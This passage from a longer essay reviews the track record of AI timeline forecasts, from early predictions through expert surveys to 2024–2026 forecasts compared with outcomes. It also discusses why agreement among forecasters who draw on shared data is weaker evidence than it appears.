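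Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined such predictions more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), which covered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating back to 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote, which is suspicious, because forecasters in different decades can't all be right that it is 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Katja Grace later showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

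This record is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it does not show that forecasters of general AI are usually too optimistic. Until general AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong, so every failure on the list is bound to be an optimistic one. For example, a 1965 prediction that it would take 300 years can't be proven too pessimistic until general AI exists.

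Experts in polls have given later dates than the pioneers did. In a 2012–2013 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median estimate was even odds of general AI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Experts surveyed in 2022 gave 2060, those surveyed in 2023 gave 2047, and LEAP's experts now give 2050. These dates have moved little in more than a decade, so the expected wait has become shorter. This could mean that the first experts were about right, or that mid-century sounds reasonable to people who are unsure.

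### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

In recent years, most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own, with what had happened by October.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
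| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

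The last forecast comes from the newest large survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts published in 2026. More than 1,000 researchers answered it in December 2024, and their forecast was about 28 years out. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts did somewhat better in 2025, when their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2040.

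Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Six months later, he could say this only of Anthropic and some of its customers, not of programming in general. Todd finds that people would have forecast pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

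He gives two reasons for his mistakes. He expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again, and he treated benchmark scores as if they rose from their low start in a straight line rather than along an S-curve.

The review itself is biased towards finding forecasts too slow, because in October 2026 progress could already have exceeded a forecast for the end of the year but couldn't yet have fallen short of it. For example, Todd expected the leading companies to have $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of December, and he admits that this may be too high. However, the bias can't explain errors as large as those in mathematics.

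LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts quickly became outdated. Experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Judging by METR's November results and the recent doubling time, the 80% horizon should pass eight hours by early 2027.

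The panel's errors have changed its wider expectations only a little. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. A forecaster can expect fast AI progress without expecting large economic effects right away. Todd, for example, predicted both fast progress and an economy that would "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

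In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but most of them gave later median estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four in five plausible futures. Kokotajlo's group has also graded itself.

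In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. By August, new data had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on what they counted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a standard programming benchmark reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but there is no sign that it has.

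No single percentage captures how progress has compared with the AI Futures scenario. The group's original graph of time horizons contained an error, and progress was 4% faster than the corrected curve but a third slower than the published one. AI's effect on research, which matters most for the scenario, was furthest behind. One critic pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, it was at only 17% of the predicted level. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing suggests that nobody can yet measure it well.

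Forecasters can also overcorrect, as Ajeya Cotra apparently did when she replaced her January forecast of the year-end time horizon with a much higher one. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she had originally put a 60% chance on a horizon between 15 and 40 hours, a range that includes METR's estimate of 27 hours.

### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over?

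Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of general AI, because it hasn't arrived. Even a perfect forecaster of benchmark scores could be wrong about general AI if it depends on abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. Short forecasts are also easier to check than long ones, and Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders comes from predictions about the next few months. In 2025, by Erdil's account, Amodei thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years. Multiplying that time by Todd's factor of one to three gives 2027 to 2034, but nobody knows whether the factor stays the same over longer periods.

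Skill at forecasting in other fields may not carry over to AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasting platforms were generally accurate but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The questions took hours to years to resolve, not decades. Superforecasters have excellent records in politics, yet their forecasts of AI progress were among the slowest. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is still unclear how quickly that skill declines on less ordinary ones.

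Waiting a few years may do less than one would hope to show which forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 and another gives it 5%. If it arrives before then, the first forecaster's credibility relative to the second rises tenfold. If it doesn't, the second's credibility relative to the first rises by a factor of only 1.9, because the first also gave that outcome a 50% chance.

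Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often use the same data. Their dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this as a stronger signal than any one method would give. But the people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build models all read about the same benchmarks. Suppose each forecaster's error has the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

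*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth barely two.

The AI Futures Project's methods overlap in this way. Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three of its August extrapolations, which gave similar dates, and he took their agreement as a reason for more confidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Several of the November extrapolations depend on evidence about Anthropic, whether staff estimates, the company's own figures on automation or METR's assessment. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

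Shared errors have also made forecasts too late. Cotra and Tom Davidson each built models that predicted general AI from the growth of computing power. Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, judged that both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about a single image-recognition task. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.
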